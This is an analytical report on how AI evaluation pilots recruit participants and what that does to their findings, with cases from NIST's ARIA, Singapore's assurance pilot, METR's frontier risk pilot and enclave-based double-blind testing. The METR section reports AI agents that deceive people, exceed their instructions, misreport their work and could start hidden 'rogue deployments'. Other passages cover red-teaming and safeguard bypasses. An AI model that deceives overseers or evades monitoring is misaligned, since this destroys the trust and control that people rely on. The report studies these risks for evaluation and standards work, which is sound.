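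When NIST matched its questions to qualities for scoring, it could already have seen how the applications had done. If it had then left out the questions on basic functionality and response quality, application C's score in model testing would have fallen from 6.30 to 5.17, while application A's would have risen from 0.72 to 1.21. There may be reasonable arguments for either choice, but someone who has seen the results knows which applications each choice would help.

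The slides for participants and the design document of December 2024 both describe scores for four qualities, which the slides name as fairness, validity and reliability, safety, and accessibility. The scores published in 2025 cover only validity and reliability. The other three may have needed more data than the pilot produced, or NIST may have run out of time. Nothing in these records shows that a participant asked for the change, or that NIST made it to suit one. NIST could have removed doubt about the reason for the change by deciding how to score the results before testing. Organisers who have already finished testing can still calculate the scores in several reasonable ways and publish them all.

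### Anonymous participants

NIST seems to have changed its mind about naming participants. In the June draft, it planned to name them all in the pilot report and forbid them to advertise their participation. The August plan contains neither rule, and NIST's May FAQ had already offered anonymity. Under the contract, NIST may publish anonymised conversations and results, and a company may identify which of the published replies came from its application.

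In their abstract, Amironesei and colleagues give the number of organisations but not their names, and the report's appendix identifies the applications only by letter. The programme's public page, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, has the plan, the contract and the slides, but no list of participants or applicants. So these documents do not show whether a frontier developer took part.

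Even if no frontier developer took part, a frontier model may have been tested. The design document allows a team to build its application on someone else's publicly available model. A small company could have entered a travel planner that ran on a frontier developer's model, and application A, which used a proprietary model, might be such an entry. NIST should know, because it required each team to describe its base model. It could publish that information without naming the team.

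Neither the evaluation plan nor the contract excludes a company for having a conflict of interest, so such a rule can't explain why frontier developers stayed away, if they did. The short registration period, the work of building a special application and the lack of any commercial reward are more plausible reasons, although there is no direct evidence for them. A frontier developer that already tests its own models may also have seen little to gain from a test of whether they avoid revealing the plot of the television series *Friends*.

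The number of applications also makes the group look more varied than it was. NIST's *ARIA Application Teams Orientation* limited each team to one application per scenario. Five organisations entered seven applications, so either one entered three or two entered two each. Applications from the same organisation probably share a base model and safeguards, so a fault in one is likely to appear in the others. For estimating the chance of finding a fault, the pilot is closer to a sample of five than of seven.

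### NIST's 2019 study of face recognition

An open call can attract a much larger group. In 2019, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, a study of whether face recognition software works equally well for different groups of people. They tested 189 algorithms that 99 developers had submitted voluntarily.

The researchers looked at false positives, in which software wrongly matches photos of two different people. When the software compared one photo with another, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Some algorithms developed in Asian countries did not have this large difference between Asian and white faces. The researchers had not investigated the cause, but NIST suggested that the algorithms' training photos might be part of it.

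A pilot with only a few participants could have missed that exception. Suppose a third of all developers are in Asia. Five developers chosen at random would include no Asian developer 13% of the time, and the organisers might then have concluded that face recognition in general works badly on Asian faces. With 99 developers, the chance of including none is practically zero. The risk in a five-developer pilot is higher than 13% if an American agency's call mostly reaches American companies.

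Amazon did not submit its software, although it was selling face recognition to police departments at the time. The company said NIST's test did not suit a cloud service, The Washington Post reported. NIST ran the other developers' software on its own computers, whereas Amazon's customers used its software over the internet. If that was the real reason, a technical requirement kept a major vendor out of a study with 99 other developers.

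ARIA did not have this obstacle. Its participants kept their applications on their own servers because, as Schwartz and colleagues note in the design document, moving large models to the evaluator's computers has become impractical. This gave NIST less control than it had in the face recognition study, where it held a fixed copy of each algorithm that it could run again and developers could not see the test photos.

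The 2019 study also named the developers, so anyone could see that Amazon was missing and ask why. ARIA's participants are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell which companies did not take part.

### A red-teaming report that NIST never published

ARIA's public documents also leave out a separate exercise from October 2024, which Will Knight described in *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (WIRED, August 2025). The ARIA programme and Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI systems, brought AI researchers together at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Over two days the researchers attacked Meta's open-weight model Llama and products from three smaller companies, Anote, Robust Intelligence and Synthesia. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, including by leaking personal information.

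One of the researchers confirms in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that they wrote a report on the weaknesses they had found and that it never came out. The post mentions that this was in January 2025, when the US government was changing hands, without saying whether the two were connected. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, several people told WIRED that officials held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

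The account of the motive depends on people WIRED did not name, but the blog post is good evidence that the report existed. None of these sources suggests that the companies blocked it. The agreements described earlier stop a company from vetoing a report, but they would not have helped if the organiser itself decided not to publish.

The exercise took place during the pilot's testing period, but the available accounts do not show whether its participants were among the 51 red teamers or whether their conversations affected the pilot's scores. Anyone using ARIA's records to write a standard should therefore treat the exercise as missing evidence, and should not assume that red teamers found only what appears in the pilot report, because a related group had documented 139 successful methods of attack. Organisers can make such gaps less likely by giving participants and outside researchers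 the right to publish the results themselves if no official report appears by an agreed date.

### Getting more out of an open call

Open calls suit NIST partly because it repeats its evaluations. It has tested speaker recognition regularly since 1996, so a company that missed one round could join a later one. Organisers who want to turn a pilot into a standard may have only one round, in which case the first volunteers matter much more.

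Open calls also make it hard to find out why companies stay away, because a company that ignores the call doesn't send a refusal, as it might if it were invited. Organisers would have to contact frontier developers themselves to ask whether the rules put them off.

Organisers can still learn something from the companies that do apply. ARIA took requests to participate through an online form, and NIST had to accept a team before finalising the contract. Suppose 12 teams fill in such a form. The organisers turn one away because of a conflict of interest, three give up while negotiating the contract, three never deliver a working application, and five take part. The conflict-of-interest rule accounts for one of the seven teams lost. The organisers could publish those numbers without identifying anyone, and readers would learn far more from them than from "five organisations participated".

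Organisers could also keep some places free until the call closes. If no application runs on a frontier model, they could invite one that does. This would make the selection less neutral, but they can limit the effect by writing down which kinds of system the pilot needs before they see who has applied.

It is harder to keep participants anonymous while describing them usefully. Organisers can publish whether each one is a developer or a deployer, what sort of model it uses and where it is based, but in a pilot with five participants, a label such as "frontier developer, France" would identify the company. It may be better to publish each characteristic separately, for example that two of the five applications used frontier models and three of the five organisations were American.

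NIST has since started a narrower programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Its first phase will test models in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). Those fields narrow the range of likely participants, since a company with a general-purpose chatbot may have little reason to enter a genomics test. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST will grade the models with exclusive data. If developers have never seen that data, they will find it harder to prepare than ARIA's participants, who knew the scenarios in advance and tuned their applications to them.

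Five of the seven people who wrote NIST's *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* (2026) had worked on the pilot report. Organisations that use the manual for their own evaluations do not have to recruit by open call. A hospital choosing between two chatbots, for example, could test both on the same task and compare them directly, which is not possible with the pilot's example scores.

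## Recruiting deployers or frontier developers: Singapore and METR

NIST's open call limited it to those who applied. Organisers can instead approach companies directly or match them with evaluators, as the organisers of two other pilots did. In 2025 a Singaporean foundation arranged tests of AI products from a hospital, an airport, banks and other deployers. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit evaluator, assessed four frontier developers. The two pilots reported almost entirely different risks, partly because of who took part but mostly because their organisers asked different questions.

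### Seventeen deployers and sixteen testing firms

The AI Verify Foundation and its parent, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The Foundation is a nonprofit subsidiary of the Authority. Under the timetable in the Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot*, organisations expressed interest and confirmed their places that month, ran the tests in March and April, and pooled their lessons in May.

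The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists 17 deployers and 16 firms that specialise in testing AI. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore, and the rest came from Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They represented ten industries, including banking, healthcare and technology. Changi General Hospital entered a tool that summarises medical reports, Changi Airport entered a chatbot for travellers, and Standard Chartered entered a program that drafts emails for its wealth managers.

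Twelve of the applications were for the deployers' staff or other internal users, and five were for the public or customers. Sixteen were already in use, although seven were in beta or open only to selected users. Five of the "deployers" were really suppliers whose applications were meant for other businesses. A supplier can use a successful test to win customers, so it has more to gain from a lenient tester than a hospital checking its own software.

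The organisers accepted only applications that were live or about to go live and used a language model or a similar model. The tests had to be technical, so checking a company's paperwork did not count, and had to cover the whole application rather than just the model inside it. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

Some deployers and testers had already found each other, while the Foundation matched others. Pairing quickly gave deployers expertise they lacked. Many pairs needed only 50–100 hours of work over two to four weeks, though a few needed hundreds of hours. Ten testers used their own testing platforms, which saved them from building new tools.

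Because each pair designed its own test, nobody can compare the results. The tester of MIND Interview, which screens job candidates, measured how its recommendations differed by sex and race, while the hospital's tester checked medical facts. Two applications had two testers each, but in at least one of them, the airport's chatbot, the testers did different jobs. PRISM Eval tried to provoke the chatbot into unsafe answers, and Guardrails AI simulated a wide range of travellers. Unlike ISO's laboratory trials, the pilot therefore could not measure how much testers disagree. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants ask for standards under which two testers would reach the same result on the same system.

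Matching also raises a conflict of interest that the ground rules did not address. A tester had to be a separate organisation, but it could have other business with the deployer or hope to win some. This is more likely when companies pair up themselves, since they may already know each other. An organiser can reduce the problem by assigning every tester, or at least by asking each pair about current contracts and sales talks.

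### What the deployers chose to test

Each deployer decided which risks mattered most for its product, and each pair then tested some of them. Inaccurate or incomplete answers were a priority for at least 15 of the 17 applications. The next most common priorities were unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the product's use, such as rules on investment advice, each for at least nine applications.

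These choices followed closely from the products. Fourtitude, whose chatbot serves public agencies and utilities in Malaysia, worried about offending religious, cultural or racial sensitivities. Checkmate, which checks suspicious messages for scams, worried that scammers would trick it into calling a fraudulent message genuine.

A smaller group could easily have produced a shorter list. Suppose that three of the 17 deployers, the lowest number consistent with the main report, made security a priority. If the Foundation had recruited only five of the 17 at random, C(14,5) = 2,002 of the C(17,5) = 6,188 possible groups would have included none of the three. Security would have been missing from the list about a third of the time.

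Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, because deciding what to test had taken much of the time. With 300 cases, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one conversation in 100, but only a 26% chance if it occurs in one in 1,000. In a guest article in the main report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that catching a one-in-10,000 failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. It would actually take about 92,000, since 10,000 prompts would catch such a failure only 63% of the time.

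The main report advises testers to start from the risks of the particular product and to expect to create much of their own test data. Pairs had trouble finding or generating suitable data for 13 of the 17 applications. The report also recommends examining the steps inside an application. At the hospital, the tester Softserve separately checked the facts the software extracted from each report and the follow-up care it recommended. An error in the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report could make the summary useless to a doctor but might barely change a general score for the summary's quality.

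Fourteen testers used AI models as judges. The report considers such judges unavoidable for some tasks but recommends checking them against human judgements. It also found that deployers underestimate how much time human experts will need.

The organisers did not ask for access to the test results. This may have made it easier to recruit banks and other cautious companies, but it limits what anyone can conclude from the pilot. The published figures show which risks deployers cared about, but not which faults the testers found.

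The Foundation used the lessons from the pilot to plan future work. Its parent put a "Starter Kit" of voluntary testing guidelines out for consultation, covering four risks: false statements, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to attack. The kit left out unfair bias, which at least five deployers had made a priority, so it was not simply a list of the participants' concerns. Some participants asked for a scheme to accredit testers. Accreditation might well improve testing, but nearly half of the participants were testing firms, which could expect more business if they were accredited.

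The AI Verify Foundation also began recruiting another cohort. The pilot has since led to the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which Singapore has drawn on for its proposed ISO standard. The Foundation now has a section of its website for the sandbox's case studies. If the sandbox's organisers also leave the results with each pair, a committee that adopts their methods will know how companies tested their products but not how often the tests found problems.

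### Risks outside Singapore's scope

The Foundation deliberately excluded foundation models. It considered the ongoing work on their safety necessary but not sufficient, and wanted to find out whether the products built on them were reliable. A content-safety test could show whether the airport's chatbot refused a dangerous request, but nobody in the pilot had a reason to measure how much the chatbot's underlying model could help an attacker who got around its safeguards.

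The ground rules also excluded models that developers were using only internally and the procedures companies use to control their AI systems. Only three of the 17 applications used a language model to direct an agent, a system that carries out a series of steps by itself. The pilot was therefore unlikely to reveal faults that appear when an agent works unsupervised for hours.

None of the 17 was a frontier developer. The rules did not bar a frontier developer from entering a product that someone else tested, but it could not enter a model on its own. The pilot's scope therefore explains their absence better than conflicts of interest do.

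### METR's agreements with four developers

In its November 2025 *Progress Report*, METR described a plan to assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems. It would examine each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and combine the results into a public report on the industry. METR had already evaluated models for OpenAI and reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, so it had working relationships to build on. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR structure and negotiate the pilot's agreements.

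Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited text that a model writes while working through a problem). According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing. A deployer could not have provided most of this access and information.

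METR obtained much of the information through a questionnaire. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the project, describes the process in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). Every question needed an obvious connection to the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR could ask, for example, whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, and all four companies said theirs did not. METR could not ask a company to "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff checked the answers before METR received them.

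METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its confidential information METR could publish, and METR wrote the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication but did not need their approval. It made small corrections and added some information in response to their comments. METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to get company approval for some of its reports.

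The companies had other ways to limit what the public learned. Any of them could leave the pilot without announcement until it approved the release of some confidential information. The private report came before that approval, so a company could read METR's findings about itself and then withdraw. Companies could also redact or anonymise confidential information, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says that no redactions met that test apart from the exceptions noted in the report, but that companies did remove interesting details that supported its main claims.

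METR is unusually frank about how its need for good relations with the companies affected the pilot. It offered the unannounced exit partly to protect those relations, and it challenged relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither firmly supported nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot use the report to tell which of the four companies has the weakest controls.

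### What METR concluded, and about whom

METR asked whether AI agents inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It considered separately whether the agents had the skills to do this, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the agents as capable engineers that could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the job or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour,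 but its quality varied.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment at the time, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

These conclusions concern agents that intentionally cause harm inside an AI company, according to METR's description, which is reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The pilot did not cover whether a criminal could misuse a public chatbot or whether a hospital's software could misstate a diagnosis.

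They also concern only four companies. xAI, Mistral, Amazon and the Chinese developers were absent, although METR's website lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments. METR does not say in its summary of the pilot whether it invited any of them. An evaluator can test the capabilities of an absent company's model if the model is public, as METR did in 2025 with Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. But the evaluator cannot learn from the model how the company supervises the agents it uses internally.

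The four participants may have been more careful than the rest. They hold the top four places in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of safety grades for AI companies, with xAI seventh and Mistral last. But the index came out after the pilot, and in the previous edition Meta was sixth and xAI fourth. The Institute also gives OpenAI credit for working with a range of outside testers, so a company can improve its grade by joining assessments. The ranking is a reason to suspect that METR's volunteers were better than average, but it is weak evidence of how much better.

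It is also unclear which way this would bias METR's conclusion. A company that did not take part might have poorer monitoring, which would make a rogue deployment easier to hide, or less capable agents, which would make one harder to start. METR's findings may not hold for the whole industry.

### Comparing the two lists of risks

The table lists the priorities of Singapore's deployers alongside METR's findings. The numbers are minimums because the deployers may have prioritized some risks in more cases.

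| Risk | Singapore, 2025: applications for which it was a priority | METR, 2026: finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate or incomplete answers | 15 | Agents sometimes misreported their own work; other errors out of scope |
| Breach of rules specific to the product's use | 9 | Out of scope |
| Unsafe content | 9 | Out of scope |
| Damage to reputation | 5 | Out of scope |
| Unfair bias | 5 | Out of scope |
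| Security | 3 | Examined only for harm by a company's own agents |
| Inappropriate disclosure of data | 3 | No separate finding |
| Too little transparency for users | 1 | Out of scope |
| Agents deceiving people or exceeding instructions to finish a task | Not listed | Routine on hard tasks |
| A small rogue deployment | Not listed | Plausible |
| A rogue deployment that survives a determined shutdown | Not listed | Beyond the agents' ability at the time |

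Swapping the participants would have changed little. If OpenAI had entered a customer-service chatbot in Singapore, its tester would probably have checked whether the answers were accurate and inoffensive, and would have had no reason under the ground rules to ask about the agents that OpenAI's researchers use. If METR had questioned Changi General Hospital, it would have found software that summarises reports and has little opportunity to do anything else.

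Most of the difference therefore comes from the question each pilot was meant to answer. But METR could answer its question only with the help of frontier developers, and if all of them had refused, no number of deployers could have replaced them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release. These risks can also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model.

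The choice of participants mattered more within each pilot. Singapore's list would have been shorter if only five deployers had taken part, and it might have put more weight on unsafe content if more than five of the 17 applications had served customers or the public. METR's findings could have changed if Meta had refused and xAI had joined, but nobody can estimate by how much because METR avoided comparing the companies.

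Some of the difference is also due to timing, since Singapore's tests took place almost a year before METR's and AI agents became more capable in between. A pilot of deployers today would probably include more agents and could reveal part of what METR found. If a bank's coding agent claimed to have fixed an error that it had only hidden, the bank would notice if it checked the code. But it might well record the problem as inaccuracy, and organisers who read only the category would miss the deception.

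An organiser should therefore settle the question before deciding whom to invite. If a standard covers customer-service chatbots, a frontier developer's refusal may matter little, since many deployers can supply a chatbot that runs on its model. But other companies can't replace a frontier developer that refuses to help test a standard on how developers control their own agents.

### What a voluntary invitation costs

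METR's invitations gave it access that NIST did not seek in its open call, and METR could name the companies that took part. In return, it had to accept terms that the companies would agree to. Cotra points out that the questionnaire gave METR no way to discover problems it had not already thought of. A developer might have a dangerous practice that no outsider has imagined, so no outsider could justify asking about it.

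Confidentiality also meant that fewer people could correct mistakes. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence for the pilot's report. Cotra recalls that new considerations and interpretations came up when the group could talk to more colleagues. Organisers could plan for this by agreeing at the start on a few outside reviewers who may see everything.

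The terms of METR's later work with Anthropic show why the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined one part of Anthropic's report on its own risks. Anthropic could redact or veto the review, and did neither. But the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had little independent evidence to publish.

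METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* followed two weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had much deeper access and could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. Under the new terms, METR could state that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the pilot, it had disclosed redactions only when it judged them highly relevant.

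This can be enough for a reader who wants a trustworthy opinion on a company's risks, but not for a committee writing a standard. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that companies need to know what their competitors do in enough detail to copy it and find out whether it works for them. They learn this mainly from published work, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Outside scientists also need the evidence to judge whether the evaluators did a good job. If a pilot's evaluators report only that one company's monitoring worked well, a committee cannot write a requirement based on that.

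Commercial secrets make such details hard to publish, and Cotra accepts that some redactions are necessary. But an organiser can negotiate the redactions before testing begins, when neither side knows which details will be embarrassing. The agreement could list what the company may withhold and what it must allow the organiser to publish, such as the share of its agents' work that it monitors.

The right to leave unannounced is harder to justify, although it may persuade reluctant companies to join. Suppose an organiser invites six developers, two of which have a serious fault that the assessment is certain to find. If nobody can leave unannounced, each developer has a 60% chance of joining. The chance that the report covers at least one of the faulty developers is then

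1 − 0.4² = 84%

Now suppose that the right to leave raises each developer's chance of joining to 90%, but that half of the faulty ones withdraw after reading their private reports. Each faulty developer then has a 45% chance of appearing in the report, and the chance that at least one appears is

1 − 0.55² = 70%

More companies would take part, but the public would be less likely to learn of the fault. With these numbers, the right to withdraw helps only if fewer than a third of the faulty developers use it. The right may still do some good when a developer withdraws, because that developer has read about its fault and can fix it.

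Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from the companies that remain. If all six developers join and the two with the fault leave, a report that mentions only the other four will make the fault look rare. If the organiser adds that two of the six companies withdrew after receiving their findings, readers will know that up to a third of the six may have the fault.

METR does not say in its summary whether any company declined or withdrew. Organisers who think they need to let companies leave without a public announcement could end that option once a company receives its private report. Alternatively, they could keep the companies anonymous but publish how many refused or left at each stage, as after an open call. There are so few frontier developers that journalists might guess the names, so the organisers should tell companies about this plan in the invitation.

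## Testing when the strongest model or the test questions cannot be shared

METR could assess four developers only because they agreed to show it their models and records. In other pilots, the developer may refuse to hand over its model, and the evaluator may not want the developer to see the test questions. Encrypted hardware can now hide the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. Organisers who still cannot get the model can rely on a government's access to it, test a substitute, or plant faults in a system of their own.

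### Google's model and AVERI's questions

An evaluator usually has to send its questions to a closed model's developer, which can log them. Even if the developer promises not to keep them, they could accidentally be copied into the next model's training data and inflate later scores. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), earlier research found strong signs of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. The evaluator could avoid the problem by running the model privately, but it would need the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator a frontier model's weights to keep a test secret.

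On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a double-blind test of its model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the evaluators' questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI used questions from AILuminate, MLCommons's safety benchmark, on subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the role of PySyft, the nonprofit's software for working on data that its owners do not share.

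In AVERI's test, the participants and the public had access to the following:

| | Google | AVERI | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | No |
| Test questions | No | Yes | No |
| The model's answers | No | Yes | No |
| Findings | A confidential report | Yes | No score |

Google staff had helped to write AILuminate, so AVERI's choice of questions mattered. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. Outside suppliers had written them under nondisclosure agreements, and MLCommons had not shared them "broadly" with the working groups that design the benchmark. That wording leaves open whether a few members had seen some of them. Organisers of a similar pilot could remove this doubt by listing everyone who has read the questions and where each person works.

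### How the hardware kept both secrets

The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. Each chip signs messages using secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. Anyone can check a signature against the manufacturer's published certificates to confirm that it came from a genuine chip. The chip encrypts the memory with a separate key, which it creates each time the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

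Encryption would do little to protect the questions if a program inside the enclave sent them to Google, so both sides also needed to know which software was running. As each layer of software loads, the enclave computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the software. The chip signs these fingerprints, and each participant compares them with the ones it expects before sending anything secret, a check called remote attestation. Each participant also supplies a new random number for the chip to sign with the fingerprints, so nobody can pass off an old signed message as new.

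A fingerprint is useful only if the participants know what the software does, and both may want to hide some of their code. Google's code for running the model, for example, could reveal how the model works. Trask and colleagues point out that such a program consists of many small operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, that are not secret by themselves. The owner can therefore hide the part that shows how the operations fit together. Another program then checks that the hidden part uses only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This lets the evaluator approve the code without reading all of it.

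The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to work together, and prepare the model, the questions and their code.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. That side can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both check the signed fingerprints of the software.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange fake versions of the model and the questions to practise on.
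5. Both upload their real material over encrypted connections.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, including the check on any blacked-out parts, and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they chose in advance.

A developer can still stop such a test by rejecting the code or, if it rented the enclave, by switching the enclave off. But it has to do so without seeing its model's answers, so it cannot withdraw because they were bad. In METR's pilot, by contrast, a company could read its private report and then leave.

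### Where the evaluators still had to trust Google

Google did not manage to run Gemini using only operations from publicly available software, because replacing its own operations would have taken too much engineering work. As a result, AVERI could not inspect all the code or check it all against an approved list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. For the code it could not check, AVERI had to rely on the enclave's other protections and on Google's good faith.

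Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, the report on what the enclave was running. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated how Google builds it. But nobody else can build an identical copy and compare fingerprints, because each build includes Google's private signing keys.

These weaknesses matter more because Google also owned the computers. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not work together against them. Evaluators can normally assume that a cloud company has no interest in their questions, but Google had built the model they were testing. An earlier trial avoided this overlap. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes how Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used an enclave on Microsoft's cloud in 2024, with Microsoft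 and NVIDIA verifying it. The organisers of a new pilot could likewise rent the enclave from a company that has no model in the test.

Even a well-designed enclave can have ordinary security flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) covers a different system, which Meta built around enclaves (also called trusted execution environments, or TEEs). The auditors found 28 issues, eight of them serious enough that attackers might have bypassed the privacy protections. In one case, the system loaded some settings after it had computed its fingerprint, so a malicious employee could have used those settings to run harmful code without changing the fingerprint. The audit does not show that Google's enclave had the same flaw, but it is a good reason to have a security firm with no part in a pilot examine the enclave before anyone relies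 on it.

The organisations that took part in the exercise also wrote the main account of how well it went. Of the technical report's 30 authors, 15 give Google as an affiliation, and its lead author gives both Google and OpenMined. OpenMined thanks Google for early funding of PySyft. AVERI took no payment for its work, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The report discloses its main technical weaknesses, and nothing in it suggests that Google saw any of the test questions. A standards body should still want someone else to repeat the exercise before recommending the method.

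### What the pilot did not measure

According to MINT Research's account of Carly Tryens's *AVERI Pilot Report*, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Nobody published a score, so the pilot showed that two organisations could run such a test, but not how safely Gemini behaved or whether hiding the questions changed the result. Organisers could measure the effect of hiding the questions by also running a comparable set that the developer has had for months.

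If the developer cannot see the questions or grades, it cannot object to a faulty question or a wrong grade. An independent reviewer could check a sample of both on the developer's behalf. The written report also needs care, because a detailed description of the model's worst answers could reveal much of what the enclave was used to hide.

An enclave also does not show that a developer has uploaded the model its customers use. Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, according to research that MINT Research checked. A company could similarly upload its most cautious version for a safety test. To guard against this, the evaluator could send some harmless questions to both the uploaded model and the public product and compare the answers. The enclave could also record a fingerprint of the weights, so a later evaluator could tell whether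 the model had changed.

Google did not submit its strongest model. It submitted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which it had described as the fastest and cheapest in its family. The *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) is dated 22 July 2025, 13 months before the announcement, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) shows that a newer Flash-Lite model existed by March 2026. The submitted model fitted on a single NVIDIA chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 such chips. Evaluators would then also have to protect the connections between chips, because the timing of messages between them could leak information about the model, according to the 2024 trial's report.

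Using an enclave should not make the computing much more expensive, since NVIDIA's own measurements show a slowdown of under 5%. People's time is the larger expense. In the 2024 trial, agreeing on a computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everybody on the same call. Only 71 seconds of that (4%) went to transferring the data and running the test. By 2026, with real secrets at stake, Trask and colleagues considered legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. A pilot's organisers should record how many hours these take, because every company covered by a standard that required enclaves would have to spend that time too.

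Google's participation is some evidence that a frontier developer will accept a test whose questions and grading it does not control. But Google risked little, because the model was old and inexpensive and no score was published. Developers may soon have stronger reasons to agree, because an Illinois law will require the largest ones to commission independent audits from January 2028. An enclave would let them do so without handing over their weights.

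### Testing agreements with the US government

A government can sometimes get access that a private organiser cannot. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, then a new part of NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

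The agreements soon produced public results. In November 2024, the American institute and its British counterpart reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. In most cases, the American testers were able to get around the safeguards they examined by using publicly known tricks. A month later, the two institutes reported on OpenAI's o1. The model solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. The difference was only four challenges, but the institutes needed OpenAI's help to measure it before release.

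Access to a real product can also reveal faults that no substitute would have. In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI reported that an attacker could have combined them with another technique to take over the agent's session about half the time, and that it fixed the flaws within one business day. The flaws were in OpenAI's own software around the model, so an open-weight model in a laboratory would not have had them.

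An access agreement does not hide the test questions from a developer that runs the model on its own servers. This was a minor problem for o1, since the 40 challenges were already public, but it would be a serious one for a secret test of whether a model can help attack a power grid. Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind tests to be particularly useful for cybersecurity and for government evaluators, who could combine an enclave with the access they already have.

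A government evaluator has no competing product to sell, but it may be under political pressure. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) said in November that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

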